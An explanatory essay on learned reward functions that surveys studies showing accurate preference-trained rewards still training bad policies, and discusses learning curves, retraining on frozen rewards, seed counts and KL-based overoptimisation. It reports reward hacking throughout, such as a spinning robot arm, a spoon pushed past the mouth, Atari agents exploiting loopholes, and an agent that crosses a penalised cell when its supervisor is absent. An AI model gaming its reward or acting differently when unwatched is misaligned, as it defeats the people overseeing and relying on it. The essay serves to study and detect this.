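The bounds allow an accurate reward to train a bad policy. To demonstrate a clear case, researchers have to test the reward on held-out comparisons, train a policy on it, and then check that the policy isn't bad only because the training algorithm did a poor job. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) did all of this on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to spoon food into a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

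Each task comes with a true reward, which Tien and colleagues used to train an expert policy and to label the data. They recorded 324 runs of the expert, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. Comparing every run with every other gave 52,326 labelled pairs. They fitted a small neural network to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. They then trained policies on the network's output for a million steps and, for comparison, trained others on the true reward for just as long.

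| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast, even though the learned reward correctly scored an ordinary run with a folded arm below a run that reached the target. The Itch Scratching policy turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

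The test accuracies may be less impressive than they look because the runs came from six noise levels. If each level supplied the same number of runs, about five in six pairs compared runs from different levels, which are often easy to tell apart.

### Is the reward or the training algorithm at fault?

A low success rate doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, since the algorithm may have failed to find the behaviour that the reward scores highest. To separate the two explanations, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the bad policy trained on it and the good policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the spinning policy an average return of 44.988 and the good policy 3.395. The figures were 277.2 against 124.0 in Feeding and 16.6 against 10.3 in Itch Scratching. Because the bad policy scored higher in all three tasks, the algorithm wasn't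 at fault, and a better one would not have replaced the bad policy with the good one.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the training algorithm was at fault instead of the learned reward when the reward was learned from 52,326 pairs. That reward had a validation accuracy of 0.997, but the policy trained on it earned a true return of only 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward still scored the better policy higher, at 816 against 191. With only 780 pairs, the learned reward did score its own worse policy higher. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah is easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

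If the bad policy scores higher in this test, the learned reward is wrong about those two policies. But a higher score for the good policy doesn't rule out some other bad policy, which the algorithm never found, with an even higher learned return. Cross-scoring also requires a good policy for comparison, and getting one usually requires the true reward.

### How a spoon ends up behind the head

The Feeding reward went wrong over the distance between the spoon and the mouth, which the true reward penalizes. Instead of this distance, the network receives the difference between the two positions along each axis, which is negative on one side of the mouth and positive on the other. Almost every run in the data approached the mouth from in front, so nearly all the front-to-back differences had the same sign. On that side, the signed difference gives the same information as the distance.

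With invented numbers, and counting positions in front of the mouth as negative, the two versions compare as follows.

| Position of the spoon | Signed difference (cm) | Correct reward: minus the distance | Learned reward: the signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Close to the mouth | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the mouth | 20 | −20 | 20 |

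The test runs came from the same noisy expert, so they hardly ever reached the last row, and the error barely lowered the reward's accuracy. But a policy in training gains learned reward by moving the spoon to the mouth, and gains more by pushing it further. Tien and colleagues confirmed this by computing how the learned reward changes with each input. It kept rising at a nearly constant rate, whereas a correct reward would start to fall once the spoon reached the mouth.

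In Reacher, the arm learned to spin because the learned reward increased with joint speed, which should not have mattered. In the data, faster joints went with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. This made little difference within the range of speeds in the data, but a spinning arm reaches speeds far outside that range, where the small weight adds more reward than the arm could get by reaching the target.

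### What made the rewards worse?

Tien and colleagues then found that removing inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as joint angles and joint speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policy. Putting them back made the policy worse, almost in proportion to the number restored. The same change didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position, an input the reward needs.

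Hiding a relevant input did much more harm. In one version of Feeding, the learned reward trained a policy that succeeded 97.3% of the time, but without information about where the food was, the success rate fell to 4%. That policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The task was still possible, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. In Itch Scratching, the network did receive everything needed to work out whether a scratch had happened, but it had to combine contact, movement and force to do so, and neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Adding one input that indicated a successful scratch improved the policy drastically.

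Noisy labels also led to worse policies, sometimes without lowering the reward's test accuracy. Labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities were wrong less than 3% of the time, and rewards fitted to them did at least as well in testing as rewards fitted to perfect labels, but trained far worse policies. In Feeding, the noisy-label reward had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the perfect-label reward did on the reward's training data (0.136 against 0.165), but a larger one on the steps visited during policy training (0.164 against 0.130).

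Tien and colleagues measured how far each policy's steps differed from those in the reward's training data. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of steps apart and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence in both directions. The table gives the sum of the two estimates.

| Task | Added difficulty | Shift without it | Shift with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Food hidden from the reward | 4.7 | 45.7 |
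| Feeding, all inputs | Noisy labels | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, irrelevant inputs removed | Noisy labels | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Feeding | Irrelevant inputs | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Itch Scratching | Irrelevant inputs | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Itch Scratching | No input for a successful scratch | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Reacher, 7,140 pairs | Noisy labels | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reacher, 52,326 pairs | Noisy labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The policy usually shifted more when the reward was harder to learn, but in two of the eight comparisons it shifted less. The size of the shift is therefore only a rough warning sign, since a policy can also change a lot in harmless ways.

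Validation accuracy was also a poor guide to policy performance. Some rewards with an accuracy of 0.995 trained worse policies than rewards fitted to less data with an accuracy of 0.985. In Reacher, going from 7,140 to 52,326 pairs raised test accuracy from 0.962 to 0.966, while the policy's true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7. In Feeding, however, accuracy and success rate both rose with the amount of data, accuracy from 0.891 to 0.960 and then 0.976, and success rate from 6% to 44% and then 60%. When Tien and colleagues varied network size, validation accuracy also tended to agree with the policy's performance.

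Two attempted repairs failed. One subtracted a penalty whenever a classifier judged a step to be unlike the reward's data, but the policies got even worse, apparently because they could exploit errors in the classifier as well. In each of 50 rounds, the other added comparisons involving ten new runs of the latest policy and continued training both the reward and the policy, but the policies remained poor even though test error stayed low.

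### The wrong function with the right behaviour

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found nearly the reverse case. They fitted networks to the true reward's values on steps taken by an expert policy, which should be much easier to learn from than human preferences. One network learned the reward for a small grid, shown as an image, in which an agent earns 1 for stepping onto a goal square and 0 otherwise. The goal was in one of two corners, chosen at random.

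The true reward depends on whether the agent now covers a square that held a goal one step earlier. The network's output depended almost entirely on the later of the two images, which on its own doesn't show what was under the agent. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was instead outputting 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not. In the training data this rule always agrees with the true reward, because the only way to make the goal disappear is to stand on it.

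They tested the guess with images that could never occur in the game. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, as if the agent had just reached it. When they placed goals in both corners and put the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1. With many goals, the output was strongly negative.

The researchers then trained policies in a new grid that had a goal in both corners. The learned reward's values there were badly wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. But policies trained on it did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still hid one of the two goals and so scored higher than anything else the agent could do. The reward would fail in a grid with an object that deleted every goal, since the agent would get the highest reward for touching it.

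In the Atari game Seaquest, a network fitted in the same way relied mostly on the score display in the corner of the screen. A policy trained on it earned 712 points, compared with 1,746 for one trained on the true reward. With the display removed, the network's output became noisy, but a new policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 under the true reward. These policies were far from the best, though Michaud and colleagues describe the 540-point one as better than random.

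Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a reward computes the right thing. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of rewards that estimate how far a robot has got with a task, makes the same point, noting that policy results also depend on exploration, the policy's design and the environment. The grid reward and the Feeding reward both relied on a shortcut that held throughout their data. The agent in the grid could not gain anything by breaking the shortcut, but the feeding robot could, just by pushing the spoon a little further.

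### Misleading clues in fixed datasets

Tien and colleagues had thousands of comparisons and many bad runs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied a harder situation, in which the reward must be learned from a fixed dataset with few failures. They built six grid tasks and limited low-scoring runs to 10% of the data, reasoning that people avoid collecting damaging failures.

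In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. A successful agent walks to the goal and stops there, so calm water correlates with success in the data, but an agent can also calm the water by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour is predictable in 90% of the training environments and random in testing.

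Whether a learned reward relied on the wrong clue depended partly on chance. On a task with lava, five runs of standard preference learning with 300 comparisons had an average return of 8.70 and a standard deviation of 12.83, so some runs went well and others failed badly. In a separate set of 25 runs, 6 failed, which meant the final policy had an average return of 10 or less. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and results became consistent only at around 1,500.

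Chen and colleagues also proposed a method that picks the most informative runs and inserts each into a ranked list, so that placing one run yields many comparisons. With this method, failures fell to 2 in 25, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). They measured policy returns rather than test accuracies, so their results help explain how rewards go wrong but don't show whether a held-out test would have caught the problem.

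Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested learned rewards for a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour. For picking up a cube, the learned reward was 98% accurate on held-out pairs but 54% accurate once the researchers swapped the colours. For pushing, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.7%, so a learned reward doesn't always rely on a misleading clue. Results were worse when the reward used camera images. The accuracy of one such reward fell from 100% to 5.3%, which means it ranked the pairs almost purely by colour.

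Adding the labeller's reason, "the cube is larger", and training on two tasks with opposite colours raised accuracy on the swapped test for picking from 54% to 82%. The improved rewards also trained more successful policies. But the researchers caused this shift by changing the scene, whereas the Feeding and Reacher policies reached states outside the training data without any such change.

We can't estimate from these small tasks how often an accurate reward trains a bad policy. Tien et al. deliberately picked benchmarks where it happens, and Chen et al. and Hwang et al. planted the misleading clues themselves. All three groups also used simulated labellers. The studies do show that the failure can occur with near-perfect test scores, and in Tien et al.'s experiments, mislabelled pairs and a shortage of data can't be the only causes.

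### Human labels, camera images and a physical robot

Two studies from late 2026 extend the evidence to human labels and larger models. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) replaced policy training with a search. At each step, a planner starts from the next 20 actions an imitation policy would take and makes 256 noisy copies of that sequence. It scores the copies with the learned reward, takes a weighted average of them, and carries out the first action of the average. A harder search gives more of the weight to the top-scoring copies.

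For a drawer-opening task, one of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips without being told which was better. The reward fitted to these labels was 97% accurate on held-out pairs, the highest accuracy in the study. A hard search with this reward left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, and the arm typically pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The imitation policy alone and an equally hard search with the true reward each opened the drawer in 10 out of 10 runs.

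The problem came from 55 pairs the labeller had marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, the search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well after they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 "can't tell" pairs instead, it never opened the drawer. The planner chooses among slight variations of a single plan, so it depends on the distinctions a person finds hardest to make. Another drawer reward, fitted to 500 simulated labels, was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its correlation with the true return across the planner's candidates was only 0.07.

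Cross-scoring could have missed the fault in the human-label reward, because that reward ranked whole episodes sensibly. As the planner searched harder, the true return of the completed episode fell, and so did the learned reward's score for it. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good over 20 steps but failed when it planned again. An equally hard search with the true reward worked, so the fault lay in how the learned reward scored short plans.

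Harder search improved results on a window-opening task with every number of labels tested. On the drawer task, it was no longer harmful with 2,000 simulated labels. On a plate-sliding task, it reduced the true return from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 labels.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, a large reward model that scores a robot's performance from video frames and a written instruction, in this case to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a run that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer runs made up only 17% of the failures, and successes scored above the other failures about 91% of the time (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

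Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own signal for task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Most of the starting policy's failures achieved little and averaged low Robometer scores, so opening any drawer raised the score a lot. In 120 trials per condition on a physical robot arm, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

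These policies opened the right drawer more often than before, so calling them bad would be an exaggeration. The results were worse on a stacking task. In one of three arrangements of the cubes, which Luo and colleagues had picked out before training, the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, though it fell to zero in the other two.

Robot rewards don't always pass held-out tests, especially if the tests include realistic failures. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human rankings of real robot runs. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would get 50%. The models gave high scores to runs that spilled food or knocked into a bowl, which Tian and colleagues blame on training data made up mostly of successes.

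Some evidence also links better test scores to better policies. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward's accuracy on held-out runs and the success of the trained policy, across three simulated tasks. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, reports that versions with better test results also trained policies faster on two simulated tasks. Lee and colleagues compared rewards ranging from an untrained base model to fully trained models, and such a wide range tends to raise the correlation. They also measured only success. When Luo and colleagues trained policies on RoboReward-8B, which Lee and colleagues later released, success rose by 5.9 points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points.

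## What does a learning curve show about the learned reward?

A learning curve plots a policy's average return against the number of training steps. If the test setting supplies a true reward, researchers can plot the return under both the learned reward and the true reward. Training raises the return under the learned reward, and the return under the true reward shows whether the policy is getting better at the task. Each point averages runs of the policy at that step, so the plot covers the behaviour that training produces, which a held-out test set may not contain.

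Because the learned reward has an arbitrary scale and zero point, the gap between the learned-reward and true-reward curves is meaningless, as is the point where they cross. Only the curves' directions matter, and even those can mislead if the reward changes during training. For example, Ibarz and colleagues trained the reward and the policy together in their Atari experiments. Every 100,000 steps, they updated the reward on a growing set of labelled clips and reset its mean to zero and its standard deviation to 0.05.

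Suppose the learned reward is perfect. Early in training, the labelled clips average 1 point per step with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the policy averages 1.5. That is one standard deviation above the mean, so the policy's learned reward is 0.05 per step. Later, the clips average 4 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the policy averages 6. That is again one standard deviation above the mean, so the learned reward is still 0.05, although the policy's score has quadrupled. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving the policy at regular points and scoring all the saved versions with one fixed copy of the reward.

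### Reading the two lines

Each combination of directions has several possible causes.

| Learned return | True return | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The learned reward is right about the behaviour so far; the task has an easy source of points that almost any reward leads to; new labels kept correcting the reward; training stopped before the policy found an error; the average hides some failed runs |
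| Rises | Falls | The policy exploits an error in the learned reward; the labellers wanted something that the true score leaves out; the policy has found a loophole that new labels will soon close; rescaling lifted the learned line while the policy got worse; one or two runaway runs dominate the averages |
| Flat | Flat | The algorithm has bad settings or explores too little; the learned reward is nearly the same for everything the policy tries; training was too short; the starting policy is already close to the best; the task is beyond the policy; the scoring code has a bug |
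| Flat or falling | Rises | Rescaling hides the improvement; new labels made the reward stricter; the policy is also learning from something else, such as demonstrations; the learned reward can't tell good behaviour from very good behaviour, and the policy improved by luck |

Most of these have happened, or easily could have. In Q*bert, a constant reward of 1 per step was enough to train a high-scoring agent, so both lines would have risen even with a reward that contained no information about the game. The training objective for Ibarz and colleagues' agents also included a separate term for imitating an expert, so the agents' scores could improve independently of the learned reward.

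In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, Verma (2026) suggests a first check for each pattern. If the reward is stuck at zero, Verma checks whether all the responses in a group got the same score, which leaves nothing to learn from, and whether the answer-extraction code works. If the reward rises while test results fall, Verma checks the separate components of the reward and the model's behaviour. In one case the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's rewards are programs rather than learned functions, so this pattern can also occur without a learned reward.

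When the true reward curve stays low, the plot alone often can't show whether the learned reward or the algorithm is at fault. Scoring a good policy and a bad one with the learned reward can often settle the question.

### Should anyone judge a reward by the policy it trains?

Gleave and colleagues developed EPIC partly because they distrusted what they call the rollout method, in which researchers train a policy on the learned reward and then observe its behavior. The method takes a lot of computation and can lead researchers to accept a bad reward or reject a good one.

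A false negative occurs when the reward is good but the algorithm fails to optimise it, as in Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs. Michaud and colleagues give the same reason for wanting to inspect rewards directly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the conclusion about a reward may depend on the algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of computation and other settings, and that nobody knows which of these matter most. The paper also notes that, for tasks with no true reward, if human approval supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation, people will probably overlook the same mistakes in both.

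A false positive occurs when a bad reward happens to produce good behaviour. In Gleave and colleagues' example, a user ranks three states A, B, C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Say A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the user, and the learned reward assigns them 10, 0 and 5. The agent goes to A, which is also the best state for the user. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, and the user gets 0 instead of the 5 available at B.

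The maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues contains a false positive. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and they compared that policy with new ones trained on the finished reward. They also trained new policies in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The figures are average true returns, and each figure for new policies comes from nine training runs.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policies, same maze | New policies, second maze |
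|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Judged only by the policies trained alongside them, both AIRL rewards would have seemed about as good as the true reward. Gleave and colleagues summarized their position on a conference slide as "We learn rewards, not policies." The reward fitted to preferences shows why a good reward can be more useful than a good policy. Policies trained for the first maze run straight into the wall of the second, but the reward still trained good policies there.

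One reply to the critics is that people want good behaviour, and a reward is only a means to it. Some of the critics' own work supports this. Gleave and colleagues point out that no measure of distance between rewards can guarantee a loss in every environment. An environment might move the agent to a random state whatever it does, in which case every policy is equally good and even the worst reward causes no regret. Michaud and colleagues accept that some of the flaws they find by inspection may never stop a policy from succeeding.

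McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) concede in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that someone who only needs a policy that works passably in the exact training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. But they think this should count as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as a training aid, rather than as learning a reward.

How useful a learning curve is seems to depend on what people plan to reuse. A company that installs a finished policy in the same environment where it measured the true return already has the number it needs. If the company wants to train a larger policy on the same reward next year, or move the robot to another building, that measurement is much less useful. Comparing the rewards directly doesn't fully solve the problem. Gleave and colleagues say that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout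 method, is informative only about the transitions in the test.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

To test their learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward from the best run of their normal method in each of the nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though learning should be easier without the bad early versions of the reward.

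The two-line plots for these three games show the learned return rising sharply while the score collapses. The score fell when the agent found a loophole in the learned reward. With the same method and labels collected throughout training, agents had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. An agent trained on the true reward in Private Eye scored less, at 42,500.

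Ibarz and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels that arrive during normal training. Once the agent uses a loophole often enough, clips of it reach the labeller, who prefers other clips, and the next version of the reward scores the loophole lower. This doesn't take many labels. Under their schedule, the labeller compared roughly 50 pairs of clips per 100,000 steps at the start of training and only about five at the end. If the agent spent a fifth of its time on a loophole, 36% of random pairs would include at least one clip of it, so even a set of five pairs would usually contain such a clip.

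In normal training, the score also sometimes dropped while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but these drops were temporary. A recovery from such a drop is evidence that the labelling works. It is weaker evidence about the learned reward at the end of training, because by then the policy has moved away from the loopholes that earlier labels closed and may never have tried the remaining ones.

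The collapses are clear, but the published curves show only one run per game. The three games are also the ones that Ibarz and colleagues added to their set because they are hard to explore, and two of them award points very rarely. In the other six games, agents trained on frozen rewards still performed reasonably well.

### More training for the policy, a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues studied relearning failures in more detail, using HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. They call the policy that trains alongside the reward the sampler, because it supplies the clips for labelling. They call a new policy trained on the frozen reward a relearner. In each run, a program labelled 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million steps to 8 million. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on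 each reward.

With a larger budget, the sampler's true return rose while the relearners' fell. The relearners used the same algorithm and settings as the sampler, so a weaker algorithm can't explain the drop. Tuning the budget by the sampler's learning curve would have selected the rewards that were worst for training other agents.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the preference data explains why a reward learned with a larger step budget can be worse for relearning. The 2,000 comparisons were collected in 50 rounds of 40. With a budget of 1 million steps, the sampler trained for 20,000 steps between rounds, so the clips showed its slow progress from stumbling to running. With 8 million steps, it trained for 160,000 steps between rounds and soon ran well, so most of the clips showed good running. Few comparisons then linked bad running to good, and the reward may have overfitted to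 small differences between good runs. Such a reward gives poor guidance to a relearner, which starts with random movements.

In Reacher, the policy went wrong by moving past the best behaviour in the data, but here a policy may go wrong because it starts out worse than most of the behaviour in the data. The sampler didn't have this problem because, while its own movements were clumsy, it had early versions of the reward that were fitted to clumsy movements.

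The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence is a plot of two example datasets, one from each end of the range. A stronger test would keep the 8-million-step budget and add comparisons of poor runs. In a small grid world, more training of the sampler didn't hurt the relearners, but it eventually increased the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards. McKinney and colleagues think a gradual decline is unlikely in the grid because the sampler either finds the best policy for each version of the reward or fails to explore at all.

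Another grid shows how two rewards can have nearly the same learning curve but produce very different relearners. A wall with a narrow gap divides the 20 by 20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. The sampler stayed inside most of the time, so the data contained little about the outside, and the network's reward values there were close to arbitrary. Some outside cells got a higher learned reward than any inside cell.

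In 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then averaged the outputs of five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the data. With this change, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers performed about the same as before.

Averaging helps because the five networks make different mistakes where they have no data. If the errors in about 200 outside cells were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the largest would typically be about 2.7. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.2. A good inside cell that is 2 units better than the average outside cell would score below the most overrated outside cell with one network, but above it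 with the average of five. Real networks share some of their errors, so the benefit is smaller. An ensemble would probably not have fixed the Feeding reward from the previous section, since every network would have learned from spoons that approached the mouth from the front.

A good learning curve from a policy trained alongside its reward model shows that the policy reached a certain true return in that environment, and that the series of rewards, updated with new labels during training, was good enough to get it there. It doesn't show that the final reward alone is good enough to train a new policy. Relearning tests this by training a new policy from scratch on the final reward, which takes at least one more full training run.

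### Rewards that survived retraining, and one that ran away

Some learned rewards pass this test. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In a pandemic simulator, the hand-written reward omits the political damage from lockdowns, so the policy keeps strict rules even when infections are low. In a diabetes simulator, it prioritizes low treatment costs, and the policy sacrifices the patient's health to save money.

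In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the fitting procedure favors leaving both runs' rewards unchanged. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the procedure favors lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. In the experiments, the preference labels came from the true reward.

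Because of McKinney and colleagues' findings, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, using new random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices). In the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators, these policies got close to the best possible true return. When the researchers trained for more steps than they had used during the repair, the pandemic policies improved further, but the diabetes policies eventually got worse.

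They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible if nothing else changes, but the number of steps only roughly measures how hard a policy has optimised the reward. A more efficient algorithm might reach the same bad behaviour in half the steps. The results also come from only three seeds.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report a larger test of frozen rewards in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, as a baseline for their own method. Each of their seven tasks has a flawed observed reward, such as a bonus that a faulty sensor triggers when a four-legged robot hits the ground hard at speed. They fitted a network to the observed rewards in early data that contained no such exploits, froze it, and continued to train the policy on its output. In five of the seven tasks, the average true return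 over ten seeds matched that of policies trained on the true reward.

One of the five was Ant, the four-legged robot. In one of its ten runs, the learned return rose far above any true return the robot could achieve, while the true return collapsed. The average over the ten runs barely changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. A reader would hardly notice this run in a plot of the average true return.

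The frozen reward failed more consistently in Absent Supervisor, a grid where the shortest path crosses a punishment cell. In the early data, a supervisor is always present and the agent is penalised for every crossing. In the full task, the supervisor is present only half the time, but the true reward still penalises every crossing. In nine of ten runs, the policy did worse than the worst policy trained on the true reward. The observed reward also stayed low, so someone looking at a plot of true and observed returns would have thought the policy had simply failed to learn.

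### How many runs are enough?

If one training run in five collapses and runs are independent, a researcher who tests a reward with three seeds has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no collapse. A failure rate this high is plausible, since 6 of 25 runs failed in one of Chen and colleagues' grid-task comparisons.

| Share of runs that collapse | 3 seeds all look sound | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | Seeds for a 95% chance of at least one collapse |
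|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 5 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 13% | 2% | 8 |

Running the same calculation in reverse gives an upper limit on the collapse rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is 63% when three out of three runs are sound and 26% when ten out of ten are.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. McKinney and colleagues' 50 relearners per budget shared ten rewards, five to each, and relearners trained on the same bad reward will tend to fail together. If the reward alone decided whether a relearner collapsed, the 50 runs would contain no more information about the collapse rate than ten. The design is still useful because it can separate variation between rewards from variation between relearners trained on the same reward. If all five relearners on one reward fail, the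 reward is probably bad, whereas one failure in five suggests a reward with errors that only some policies exploit.

Averaging runs can also produce a pattern that no individual run had. If nine runs end with true and learned returns of 100, and the tenth ends with a true return of 0 and a learned return of 1,000, the average learned return is 190 and the average true return is 90, which looks like a slightly worse method. The averaged plot then shows a large rise in learned return and a small dip in true return.

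Some robust averages can exclude failed runs entirely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six seeds to the three in their main comparison of methods and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the two best and two worst of the nine runs and averages the rest. They chose it because the returns in several settings were heavy-tailed or fell into two separate groups. This is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but if each run has a one in five chance of collapsing, there is a 74% chance that at most two of the nine collapse, in which case the interquartile mean includes no collapsed runs. Plotting a separate pair of lines for every run avoids this problem.

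### Changing the algorithm, the start, the environment or the length

Even a hundred consistent runs would be evidence about only one training set-up, because a policy encounters behaviour that the reward scores wrongly only if training leads it to that behaviour.

The algorithm affects which errors the policy finds and whether it learns at all. Ibarz and colleagues compared their results without demonstrations, obtained with the DQN algorithm, with earlier results that Christiano and colleagues obtained with A3C. In Enduro, DQN scored about 1,600 with 6,800 labels, and A3C scored 0 with 5,500. In Q*bert, DQN scored 5,800 and A3C 13,000. The two algorithms also produced different clips for labelling, so the learned rewards differed too, and neither curve establishes how well reward learning works in these games. A stronger algorithm isn't always safer. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier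 work on hand-written rewards in which larger policies sometimes earned more of the written reward and less of the true one.

The starting policy determines which part of the reward matters first. McKinney and colleagues' relearners started from random behaviour, which the large-budget rewards handled badly. A copy of the sampler, trained further on the same frozen reward, would start with behaviour that was plentiful in the data and might do well for a long time. Language model training usually starts from a pretrained model that already writes sensible text, so this failure may be less common in that setting.

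A change of environment can make a previously harmless error matter, as happened when the supervisor was missing. It can also make a good policy useless even though the reward is still good, as in the second maze.

The length of training matters because the two lines can rise together for a long time before they separate. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, both averages rose until the policy was choosing the best of 31 samples. A researcher who stopped at the best of ten would have seen no sign of the later fall.

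## How does the gap between learned and true reward change as training continues?

In the 1,000-response example, the true reward peaked at best-of-31, and this peak was easy to find because every true reward was known. With real models, researchers have to measure the true reward at many stages of optimisation. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls. To compare stages, they need a horizontal axis that measures how much optimisation has taken place.

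### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The effect of a training step depends on the algorithm, and best-of-n sampling has no training steps. Most studies of language models therefore measure optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If each response a policy gives is 100 times as likely as it was under the starting policy, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

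For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose a response scores higher than a fraction u of the starting policy's responses, with no ties. Best-of-n sampling selects it only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its frequency by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the KL divergence from the starting policy, log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for best-of-10, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

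*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound can be far too high. If a model gives only two answers to a question, each half the time, selecting among its samples can't produce a KL divergence above log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000.

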